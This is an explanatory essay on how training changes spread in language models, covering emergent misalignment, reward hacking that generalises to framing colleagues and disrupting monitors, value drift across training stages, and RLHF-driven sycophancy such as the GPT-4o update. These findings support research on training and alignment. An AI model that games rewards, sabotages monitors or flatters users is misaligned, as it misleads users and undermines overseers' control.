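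Suppose a model is describing a software fault and can call it either a "goblin" or a "bug". A trainer rewards "goblin" once, in a playful explanation where the model had a 10% chance of using the word. The gap is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 for "goblin" and +0.9 for "bug". With a step size of 0.5, the logit of "goblin" rises by 0.45 and the logit of "bug" falls by the same amount.

A plain explanation of the same fault is a similar situation, with an overlap of 0.8, so there the logits move by 0.36 each way. "Goblin" starts at 2% in this setting, which makes the weighted average change 0.02 × 0.36 − 0.98 × 0.36 = −0.35. Subtracting that average gives a rise of 0.71 in the log-probability of "goblin". A solicitor's letter has an overlap of only 0.05:

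| Situation | Overlap | "Goblin" before | Change in log-probability | "Goblin" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playful explanation | 1 | 10% | +0.81 | 21.5% |
| Plain explanation | 0.8 | 2% | +0.71 | 4.0% |
| Solicitor's letter | 0.05 | 0.1% | +0.04 | 0.105% |

The trainer did nothing to the plain explanation, but "goblin" is now twice as likely there. The letter has hardly changed.

In real networks, the overlaps between examples depend on the network, and nobody sets them by hand. Ren trained a small network on one handwritten 4 and checked its response to other digits. The network became more likely to classify a 9 as a 4, but its response to a 0 hardly changed. Its overlaps usually matched what looks similar to people. An overlap can also be negative, in which case learning one example makes the model less confident about the other.

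The overlaps change as a network learns, so a formula for one step doesn't necessarily describe a long training run. Ren assumes only that their relative sizes stay roughly stable, and *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) notes that Ren and Sutherland checked this assumption for the fine-tuning of language models. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) similarly reports that the kernel grows or shrinks during fine-tuning but its direction changes little. If this holds, one can estimate before training begins where a change will spread.

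Language models seem to have large overlaps even between unrelated texts. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) splits K into two parts. The first is the similarity between the texts' *features*, the numbers that represent a text in the network just before it produces the next fragment. The average similarity was 0.61 in one model of about three billion parameters and 0.66 in another, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Even the least similar pairs scored above zero. Tomihari proves that when no similarity is negative, this part of a rewarded update favours the rewarded word over every other word, whatever the text. The second part, which depends on how the parameters shape the features, distinguishes texts better and may counteract this effect.

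### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), staff started checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

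Mentions of the creatures increased with GPT-5.4, and staff traced most of them to Nerdy, a ChatGPT personality option that instructed the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instruction to be playful explained part of this. To find the rest, OpenAI staff looked at answers the model had produced during reinforcement learning and compared those that contained a creature word with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets, so OpenAI had unknowingly been rewarding the model for mentioning creatures such as goblins.

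That reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as mentions of goblins and gremlins became more common with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. The formula would predict this if the two settings had a large overlap. When a word is rare, the change in its log-probability depends almost entirely on the gap and the overlap, not on exactly how rare the word is. Mentions of goblins can therefore double in both a playful and a plain setting, even if they start out much more common in one than the other.

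The words also spread because OpenAI used some of the answers its models wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for SFT. A rewarded tic appeared in more of these answers, and training on them made it more common still. When staff searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, they found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". They also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate.

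OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 started training before staff found the cause. It never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress these mentions. The instruction only masks the disposition, and OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction.

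The audit is good evidence that the reward favoured the creature words. How they spread is less clear, because OpenAI does not describe a training run that removed only the reward. Shared parameters and reused answers could each account for much of the increase.

### Emergent misalignment

The goblins were a quirk of style, but a change in what a model is willing to do can also spread. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure computer code, then asked it about other things. Its answers included telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to make quick money, and calling for the eradication of humanity (recounted in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*).

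Betley and colleagues also trained comparison models. One learned from secure code, and another from insecure code that the user had requested for a good reason, such as a computer security class. Neither became broadly misaligned, so training on code, or even on insecure code, was not enough by itself to produce the effect.

Researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice, reward hacking and even unpopular tastes in music. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) produced it by fine-tuning a model on people's answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers made the model more misaligned than the most upvoted ones, but even the upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment. Some of the effect may therefore come from fine-tuning itself, which can weaken earlier safety training.

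### Persona, similarity or prior tendencies

Some researchers explain the spread by the kind of character the training implies. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* proposes that a model learning to predict text also learns to simulate the people and fictional characters in it, and that post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant. On this account, if training makes the Assistant cheat at programming, the model infers what sort of person would cheat, perhaps a malicious one, and then produces other things such a person might do.

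On this view, asking for the cheating should prevent the wider change, because someone who cheats on request isn't necessarily malicious. Anthropic reports that this worked, and the result with the security class also fits this view. The evidence is not decisive, because adding a request also changes the training text, and the update may mostly affect other texts that contain such requests. Anthropic is confident that personas are an important part of how AI assistants behave, but is less sure that they explain everything, or that they will matter as much when post-training is longer and more intensive.

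Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that similarity explains the spread better. They fine-tuned models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, then gave them 822 real user requests that a malicious model could answer harmfully. Before fine-tuning, they had measured how far each model's internal activity on each request was from its average activity on the training prompts. The closer a request was to the training prompts, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

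This distance is a rough stand-in for the overlap K, so the result is what we would expect from the formula. But the correlation of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer. Li and colleagues averaged the harm scores over groups of up to 20 requests before calculating the correlation, which removes much of the variation, and they report the layer of each network that gave the best result. More open-ended requests also tended to be closer to the advice datasets, though not to the insecure code.

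The format of the training data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. The advice versions caused more misalignment than the code versions, and changing the format reduced the rate of misalignment by 52.5% on average. If training had given the model a malicious character, that character should presumably have been equally malicious in either format.

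They also tested the persona explanation more directly. Some earlier work had suggested that different harmful datasets shift a model's internal activity in much the same direction, as they might if they all strengthened one malicious persona. The directions were similar for models trained on medical and financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77), but those for medical advice and insecure code showed almost no similarity (−0.04). Removing a medical model's own direction reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction taken from an insecure-code model raised the rate to 15.3%.

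In a further test, Li and colleagues told models to be evil, or showed them eight evil answers, without any fine-tuning. The models became harmful, but distance from the insecure code no longer consistently predicted where they would be harmful. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general switch to an evil persona. That seems right if the persona is a single one that behaves the same everywhere. But a subtler theory, in which training creates a persona that appears mainly in familiar settings, would predict much the same pattern as an explanation based on similarity.

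Distance between questions seems to predict how a learned change spreads when the questions differ in subject, but not when they differ only slightly in wording. Adding a few random fragments to the end of a question hardly changes its meaning, but it often made the answer much more or much less harmful, and distance did not predict these changes. A direction that Li and colleagues fitted to earlier harm scores predicted them better.

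A third explanation is that the behaviour comes partly from tendencies the model had before the narrow training. Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal activity on each question before fine-tuning to predict how harmful its answer would be afterwards, and accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation. They also found that, on harmful requests, the misaligned models' harm scores had an average correlation of 0.30 with those of the original pretrained model, which had received no safety training. Some of the bad behaviour may therefore be old behaviour that returns when fine-tuning weakens the safety training, much as an extinguished fear can return.

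Zhang and colleagues point out that prior tendencies cannot be the whole explanation. If they were, every narrow dataset would make the same model misbehave on the same questions, and this does not happen. The three accounts are also partly compatible. Pretraining could create the characters, the overlaps between texts and the bad habits, and the fine-tuning data could determine which of them become stronger.

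### Misalignment and lost ability

A model that gives dangerous medical advice after fine-tuning may have become less careful about harm, or it may just have lost medical knowledge. Most studies cannot distinguish these explanations because they use a small set of questions, often Betley's original eight, and have a second model score the answers.

Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark, EMERGE, to separate the two. It has 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination, flattery and dangerous content. It excludes items on the subject of the fine-tuning data, so a model trained on insecure code gets no credit for writing malware. It also measures knowledge, arithmetic and the ability to follow instructions. For each behaviour, the score is

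shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 20% to 60% therefore counts as 0.5, because it uses up half of the room for getting worse.

They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets each. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same questions with good answers, and the controls hardly shifted at all. The models themselves differed enormously:

| Model | Average shift | Change in ability, percentage points |
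|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

Lost ability may explain part of Ministral's score, but it doesn't explain Llama's well. Llama lost little ability and still shifted a good deal, while Gemma-3-4B lost much more and shifted less. Larger models were not clearly safer or more susceptible than smaller ones. Qwen3.8's near-zero score may not mean its values are sturdier, because the fine-tuning method left out part of the model's unusual architecture. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so another run might give somewhat different figures.

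Betley's eight questions were a fair measure of how much a model had changed overall, but a poor measure of how it had changed. Training on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions across the eight models, even though it increased discrimination by 0.18 on the new scale. So a model can pass the usual test for emergent misalignment even after training has made it worse.

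### When reward hacking spreads

All of this evidence comes from SFT on bad examples that someone else wrote. Anthropic had reported that models also became broadly misaligned when they learned to reward hack in its own reinforcement learning environments. Outsiders could not check this because they had no access to Claude's parameters or the details of its training. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to reproduce the result with open models and tools.

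The researchers used two Olmo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion. The models practised difficult programming problems whose scoring had three deliberate flaws. In one version, the instructions described the flaws and told the model not to use them. In another, the researchers first fine-tuned the models on about 70,000 invented documents about the flaws, then gave them instructions that didn't mention the flaws. Control models went through the same reinforcement learning with the flaws disabled.

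When the instructions described the flaws, all four models learned to cheat under most settings. With the documents alone, only the Olmo models did. The researchers then tested for other misbehaviour. These are the rates for the Olmo models that had read the documents, with two runs of each:

| Run | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor | Questions about alignment | Betley's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
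| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 65% | 4% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 39% | 10% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 25% | 9% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 15% | 15% | 1.5% | 2.7% |

The 65% figure comes from only one run on one test. The 7B control model, which could not cheat, also drifted slightly towards misalignment, so not all of the increase can be attributed to cheating. The 32B model's increase over its control is more reliable. For most runs, the researchers tested the model just after its cheating peaked, so the results may not be typical of the whole run.

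The documents about reward hacking raised misalignment scores in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had not found this effect in its model. In a setup that mistakenly combined the documents with the descriptions, one Olmo 7B run framed a colleague 71% of the time, while GPT-OSS-120B became less misaligned.

Golechha and colleagues also tried Anthropic's remedy of permitting the cheating in the instructions. On two of the tests, Olmo 7B showed the most misalignment when the prompt permitted cheating, the opposite of what the persona account predicts. But the results were unclear, and a small open model may represent its own character less strongly than Claude does.

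In a separate 2026 experiment, GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 learned to cheat when trained on a wide range of flawed programming tasks without being told about the flaws, but they showed almost no other misbehaviour. They also cheated more on new tasks, mainly ones that resembled the training or had an obvious way to score. Their scores on Anthropic's six tests of misalignment stayed close to zero, except on one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before training. Warning GPT-OSS-120B during training that cheating was terrible, so that it had to disobey to cheat, made no difference.

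Both models become broadly misaligned after SFT on bad examples, so they were not immune to this. They may have learned useful tricks rather than a new attitude. The training may also have been too short or too narrow to produce a wider change.

### What makes a change spread widely

The best-supported predictor of where a learned change will spread is how similar two situations appear to a model before training. This fits the mathematics, and Li and colleagues found the pattern in every setting they tried, though they tested only SFT. Similarity predicts the direction of spread better than its size. EMERGE shows that the size depends heavily on the model, so a result from one model doesn't reliably predict the result in another.

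It is less clear whether varied training makes cheating spread further. Golechha and colleagues suspect that their models just memorised three tricks, and that more variety would have forced them to learn a more general tendency and made them more misaligned. The experiment with GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi had that variety and produced less misalignment, but it also used no invented documents, so variety may not explain the difference. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, which put models through four games with different loopholes, found that the exploits transferred in "structured but limited ways". So far, reward hacking learned through reinforcement learning seems to spread most readily to other chances to cheat, and only sometimes to malice.

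A narrow change can also be harder to learn than a broad one. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned to give bad advice in general more efficiently and stably than to give it on only one subject. They tried several step-size schedules for training, but none clearly reduced misalignment elsewhere while teaching the narrow task equally well.

The goblin example shows one reason for this. Suppose the trainer wants goblins only in playful explanations, and uses SFT to train the model to say "bug" in plain ones. "Goblin" has only a 4% chance there, so the gap is small, each correction is weak, and it takes about 26 of them to bring the word back down to 2%. Because the overlap works in both directions, these corrections also reduce "goblin" in playful explanations from 21.5% to about 13%, which undoes most of the intended change.

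A trainer can only teach an agent to behave differently in two situations by using whatever differs between them, and must repeat both lessons many times. This was easier with the CoinRun agent, which often made mistakes when the coin was moved and so received large corrections. A trainer has far fewer chances to correct a rare bad habit, and first has to notice that it has spread.

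## How a model's values shift across stages of training

Post-training usually has several stages, and each starts from the dispositions the previous one produced. If post-training leaves a model more favourable to immigration, the cause could be any of these stages or their order.

Researchers mostly track changes in a model's values with survey questions. The answers are easy to collect, but they cover only one kind of situation, and a value should show in more than one. A model that picks "immigration helps the country" may have learned a view, a manner of speaking, or just a preference for option 1.

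### Which stage sets the answers

Bhatia and colleagues found that training on WildChat soon made a model more neutral about immigration. They call the change in a stance's probability over a training stage its *drift magnitude*. Its *drift time* is the fraction of the stage's steps that pass before the probability comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest point. The neutral answers under WildChat had a drift time of 0.09.

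The models picked up the stances most common in their training data. Among the items in each dataset that resembled the survey questions, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. This is weak evidence about the models' values. Alpaca leans supportive across topics, which looks more like general agreeableness than a view on immigration, and a model that has learned not to take sides may have learned only a way of responding.

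Bhatia and colleagues then continued training with DPO and two related methods. *PPO* (proximal policy optimization) first trains a separate *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the language model to score well on it, with a KL penalty. *SimPO* resembles DPO but drops the comparison with the starting model and mostly stops pushing once the preferred answer leads by a set margin. These are the changes in the probability of a supportive answer, in percentage points, after training on UltraFeedback, a popular set of preferences:

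| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that SFT sets most of a model's values and that standard preference training rarely changes them. The table supports a milder version of this claim. SimPO's 18-point change on immigration is larger than the 15 points that SFT on Alpaca had added, and DPO's small figure there does not show a 10-point rise in opposition. But the changes from preference training are mostly smaller than the one WildChat caused. Bhatia and colleagues also cite a later analysis of Google's Gemini that found a similar pattern in its safety behaviour.

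The researchers think preference training usually changes a model's stances little because the preferred and rejected answers in the usual datasets tend to take the same side and differ in length, tone or style. To test this, they had another model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When the supporting answer was always preferred, the drift magnitude for support on immigration was 0.53 with DPO, 0.15 with SimPO and zero with PPO. When the opposing answer was preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. The PPO result depends on its KL penalty, and a weaker penalty allowed more drift. Later stages of training can therefore change a model's stances considerably if the preferred and rejected answers take different sides.

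### One set of opinions, five training paths

Real training data usually contain several opinions in unequal amounts. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the proportions. They took multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys where the most common answer differed between two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They also compared groups by education and religion. They set aside half of the questions and reworded each of the others 25 ways for training. They then made eleven training mixtures, in which the share of examples with the first group's answer ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

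Three models with seven or eight billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, each went through five training paths. One path used SFT alone, and the other four added DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. In the main experiment, only the last stage's mixture varied, and every earlier stage used an even mixture.

The *agreement score* compares the number of the model's answers that match each group:

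agreement = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

Answers that match neither group drop out, and 0.5 means an even balance. The *amplification score* measures how much further the model leans than its data. If p is group 1's share of the training examples, then

amplification = agreement − p, when p is above 0.5
amplification = p − agreement, when p is below 0.5

For example, after SFT on data with 60% Democratic answers, the Llama model had an agreement score of 0.72, meaning that 72% of its answers that matched either party matched the Democrats. The amplification was therefore 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12. When 40% of the training answers were Democratic, the score was 0.26, an amplification of 0.14 in the Republican direction.

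Averaging the results over the three models and three pairs of groups gives these scores, in percentage points:

| Training path | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

Amplification occurred in 44 of the 45 combinations summarized in the middle column. On questions left out of training, the models' answers still leaned towards the majority in the data, but usually less strongly than the data did. The amplification persisted when the researchers mixed in five times as many general-knowledge examples, but largely disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

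### How a small majority becomes a large one

Some of this amplification comes from the scoring, which counts only a model's most probable answer. Suppose a model matched its SFT data exactly, giving the Democratic answer a probability of 60% on every question. Its most probable answer would always be Democratic, so the agreement score would be 1 and the amplification 0.4.

Liu and colleagues also calculated a score from the full probabilities. By this score, amplification shrank on every path, most of all under SFT, but did not disappear. The score has a similar flaw, however, because it measures which party's distribution of answers is closer to the model's. Suppose Democrats split 55 to 45 on a question and Republicans split 45 to 55. A model that splits 60 to 40 is more one-sided than the Democrats and gets the maximum score of 1. The two parties answer many of the questions similarly,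 so an accurate copy of the data would still appear to amplify it. This matters less to a user who sees only the top answer, since that answer is one-sided in any case.

DPO has a stronger tendency to amplify, because it changes the probabilities themselves. If a share p of the training pairs prefer answer A to answer B, the policy that minimises the DPO loss has

new odds of A against B = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

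where β sets how strongly the method holds the model to its starting policy. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.1, which makes the exponent 10. If 60% of the pairs prefer the Democratic answer, its odds rise by a factor of 1.5^10, or about 58. A model that was evenly split would end up giving that answer 98% of the time. Actual training may stop well short of this, but even a modest majority creates a strong pull.

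### Undoing a preference

The same formula shows why DPO is bad at removing a preference that a model already has. When p is one half, the factor is 1 and the odds don't change. For a model that favours the Republican answer by 99 to 1, the Democratic answer would need to be preferred in about 61% of the pairs just to bring the model to an even split.

Liu and colleagues found this pattern when they gave further training to eleven Llama models whose agreement with the Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they started, and the strongly partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing opinions to reach an even balance. A second round of SFT brought every model to an even balance with a mixture between 40% and 60%. SFT trains a model to match the proportions in its data whatever the model did before, so enough of it makes the starting point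 irrelevant.

GRPO can fail altogether, because of lock-in. The groups here had eight answers each. If a model gives the Republican answer 99% of the time, all eight will agree in about 92% of groups, and those groups teach it almost nothing about the alternative. The table gives the number of starting models, out of eleven, that no final mixture brought to an even balance:

| Training path | Llama | Qwen | OLMo |
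|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, SFT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SFT, DPO | At most 2 | At most 2 | At most 2 |
| SFT, GRPO | At most 2 | At most 2 | At most 2 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 3 | 7 | 0 |

Models trained with SFT, then DPO, then GRPO amplified imbalances in the data the least, but they were among the hardest to correct. If the final stage hardly changes a model, it won't exaggerate a new imbalance, but it also won't repair an old one.

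### The same answers after different training

Two models can also give similar answers now and respond differently to what happens next. Liu and colleagues tested this by pushing 297 Llama models towards the party they disagreed with. The *flip rate* is the share of a model's answers for its preferred party that switch to the other party's answer under pressure. All the models in this table ended two stages of training with a Democratic preference:

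| Preference after the first stage | Told to give the other answer | Last update halved | Trained on 40 opposing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| Neutral | 39% | 13% | 29% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% | 37% |

All three groups would look Democratic in a survey. But models that had started out neutral often gave way to an instruction in the prompt, while former Republicans almost never did. The former Republicans did, however, lose 59% of their Democratic answers when the researchers halved the effect of the last training stage. After three stages, the 40 opposing examples flipped 83% of the converts' answers, compared with 28% for models that had also been Democratic after the first stage.

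Some of this is unsurprising, because if the last stage caused the conversion, removing half of that stage should undo much of it. The groups also included any model with an agreement score above 0.6, so their members were not perfectly matched. The retraining result is more informative, and it resembles savings, the faster relearning of something apparently forgotten. In the other two model families, the pattern held for four of the five kinds of pressure the researchers tried.

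A model's past can affect it only through its present parameters. Many models with different parameters give the same answers to a hundred survey questions but may respond differently to a changed prompt or further training, and the agreement score doesn't measure that difference.

### Whether these answers express values

One of Liu and colleagues' checks is strong evidence against reading the answers as values. They reversed the order of the options, so that the number 1 now labeled what had been the last option. In most cases this also reversed the effect of training, and models trained on more Democratic answers gave fewer of them. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned preferences for the option labels. Someone with a political view would choose the option that expressed it, wherever it appeared in the list.

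The experiments are therefore better evidence about training methods than about values. DPO trains a preference for option 2 in the same way as a belief about taxes. A single questionnaire is no more reliable for measuring preferences that the experiments did not train, since reversing the options also changed many answers from ordinary instruction-tuned models.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) provide better evidence that something broader can change. They used questions about everyday decisions to train models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individual autonomy versus group loyalty. They presented the options in both orders and averaged the results, and they excluded all questions about work and family from the training.

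Under SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all the held-out questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. The shift was about as strong on the untrained topics of work and family as on the trained topics. According to ratings by a second model, the models also increasingly took that side when they answered in their own words, which a preference for certain option numbers could not explain. A tendency that appears across topics and formats is much closer to a value than such a preference is, although all the decisions were hypothetical and the models gave nothing up by their answers.

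Training also made it harder to get the opposite view from a model on request. To find out whether the models were refusing or had become unable to comply, Dierking and colleagues asked them which of two answers expressed the requested view. In most of the failures, the model could no longer tell. Extra training on this recognition task alone restored much of the lost ability and left the model's usual preference mostly intact. A model that keeps giving its own side's answer may therefore look committed to that side when it has only become worse at recognising the other.

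### Preferences passed on through unrelated work

Developers often train a small *student* model on answers written by a larger *teacher*, a process called *distillation*. Liu and colleagues used pairs of teachers with opposite preferences. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from each of three sets of tasks: choosing the word that completes a sentence, general knowledge, and school mathematics. The students learned only from these answers, which contained no survey questions. The table shows the difference in agreement score between the two members of each pair, in percentage points:

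| Models | Questions covered in the teachers' training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| Llama students | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| OLMo students | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen students | 1.5 | 1.0 |

On the covered questions, the students inherited 2% to 9% of their teachers' difference. This share is small, but the average was in the teachers' direction for every training path, set of tasks and pair of groups.

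Students may have picked up a preference for certain numbers, but this can't be the whole explanation. In the sentence-completion task, which also used numbered options, two paired teachers differed by as much as 65 points in how often they chose "1". But students also inherited a preference from general-knowledge questions with lettered options and from mathematics answers written out in full. Opinion training changes parameters that a teacher also uses for mathematics, and its solutions may carry hard-to-see traces of that change. The goblins in ChatGPT also spread partly through reused answers, but staff could search for the word "goblin". It is uncertain whether the teachers had values, and even less certain whether the students inherited them.

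### How approval training produces flattery

A survey normally asks a model the same question without saying what the user thinks, so it misses *sycophancy*, the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when that belief is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how training on human approval, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can strengthen this tendency.

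Suppose a user states a false belief, and people who compare answers prefer agreement to correction 60% of the time. If the answers are otherwise equally good, a standard reward model scores agreement ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41 points higher. Training with a KL penalty of weight β then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.41/β) ≈ (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β), the same factor as in DPO.

A model that initially agreed with the false belief 20% of the time would agree 27% of the time after training if β is 1, and 94% if β is 0.1. If the same majority had preferred corrections, the weaker penalty (β = 0.1) would have cut agreement to 0.4%. Optimisation pressure therefore amplifies whichever answer the reward favours, so a small bias among raters can produce a very sycophantic model.

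Real answers vary in quality, so Shapira and colleagues state the general condition as a covariance. Training increases sycophancy exactly when agreement and e^(reward/β) covary positively across the starting model's answers. If the penalty, whose strength is β, is weak, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can be enough to meet this condition.

When training pressure is slight, the average reward for each kind of answer determines which way the model shifts. This average depends on how strongly people prefer one answer, as well as how often. Suppose that in nine comparisons out of ten, 55% of people prefer the agreeing answer, and in the tenth only 5% do. The average log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer are −0.11, so the reward favours correction even though agreement won most of the comparisons. The starting model also matters, because one that is highly confident in the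 facts almost never produces an agreeing answer, which leaves very little for the reward to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then used a reward model to pick the best of several ordinary answers. With more answers to choose from, agreement rose on the questions where it had scored higher and fell on the others. One would expect this from choosing by reward, but the test does confirm that a bias measured on answers written to agree or correct carries over to ordinary ones.

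They also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a model agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to keep agreement at its original level. They prove that this changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they have not tested it in training. The method requires a program that can reliably detect both explicit and implied agreement.

Raters can prefer answers that agree with the user, whichever side of a dispute the user takes. A model trained on their ratings could become sycophantic, supporting immigration with one user and opposing it with the next. Neither answer would be good evidence of the model's view on immigration. Its stable disposition would be to agree with the user, and a survey would detect this only by varying what the user appears to believe.

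### Learning from use

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o released on 25 April 2025 made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2025), says that this and other changes, including ones to memory, had each looked beneficial but may together have made the model more sycophantic. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's further explanation that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much attention to short-term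 feedback.

This is what one would expect from Shapira and colleagues' argument, since people often rate an answer by how it makes them feel at the time. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so it is impossible to tell from the episode how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Still, the episode shows that a developer can accidentally cause a change this large in a product already in wide use.

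GPT-4o changed because OpenAI retrained it, but agents that keep notes or write their own tools can change without retraining. The most useful evidence on such agents is still the comparison by Das and colleagues, in which agents that had learned on the job failed more safety tests than otherwise identical agents that had not. Because these failures were actions rather than opinions, they are more informative than a survey asking the agents what they would do at work.

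Safety failures that appear after an agent has saved notes and tools are still weak evidence that its values have changed. If the underlying model has stayed the same, deleting the notes and tools would restore the agent's old behavior, and some of the failures may come from one badly written tool rather than a general disregard for safety. One could test this by giving the agent, and a copy without the notes and tools, tasks that the saved material doesn't cover. If the agent were no less safe than the copy on those tasks, the fault would lie in what it had saved. An agent's history can also matter, because two agents can pass the same test while keeping different notes, and a note that was irrelevant to the test may determine what an agent does on a later job.

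## Whether a learner can foresee, judge and resist its own change

A learner can avoid a change in itself only if the calculation that guides its choices takes that change into account. Some learning rules leave such changes out. A learner that follows one of these rules can repeatedly harm itself in the same way without ever lowering its estimate of the harmful act's value.

### A drink that makes later actions random

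*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of this called whisky and gold. An agent crosses a grid one square at a time towards a gold coin worth 50 points, and loses a point with each step. On the way it can pick up a flask of whisky worth 5 points. If it does, it moves at random 90% of the time for the rest of the episode (one attempt at the grid).

Two standard learners treat the whisky differently. *Q-learning* and *Sarsa* both keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow action a in situation s. After each step they move the estimate part of the way towards a target:

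Q-learning target = r + γ × the highest Q in the next situation

Sarsa target = r + γ × the Q of the action the agent actually takes next

Here r is the reward for the step, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. Q-learning is *off-policy*, meaning it estimates the rewards that would follow if the agent always made the best available move from then on. Sarsa is *on-policy*, so its estimates are based on how the agent actually behaves.

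Suppose the gold lies five squares beyond the whisky in a long corridor, and walking round the flask takes two extra steps. An agent that drinks and then walks straight to the gold earns 5 + 50 − 5 = 50 points, compared with 43 for going round. But a drunk agent won't walk straight. Its random moves cancel out on average, so it advances about one square in ten steps and needs about 50 steps to reach the gold:

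| Choice | Reward if every later move is the best one | Reward with the moves that really follow |
|---|---|---|
| Drink the whisky | 50 | 5 |
| Walk round it | 43 | 43 |

Q-learning works from the middle column and drinks the whisky, while Sarsa works from the last column and goes around it. Leike and colleagues found this pattern when they trained Rainbow, a program based on Q-learning, and then gave the same program Sarsa's update. They also mention that Rainbow quickly learns to avoid the whisky if it learns from three steps at a time instead of one, presumably because the longer stretch includes some of the drunken moves.

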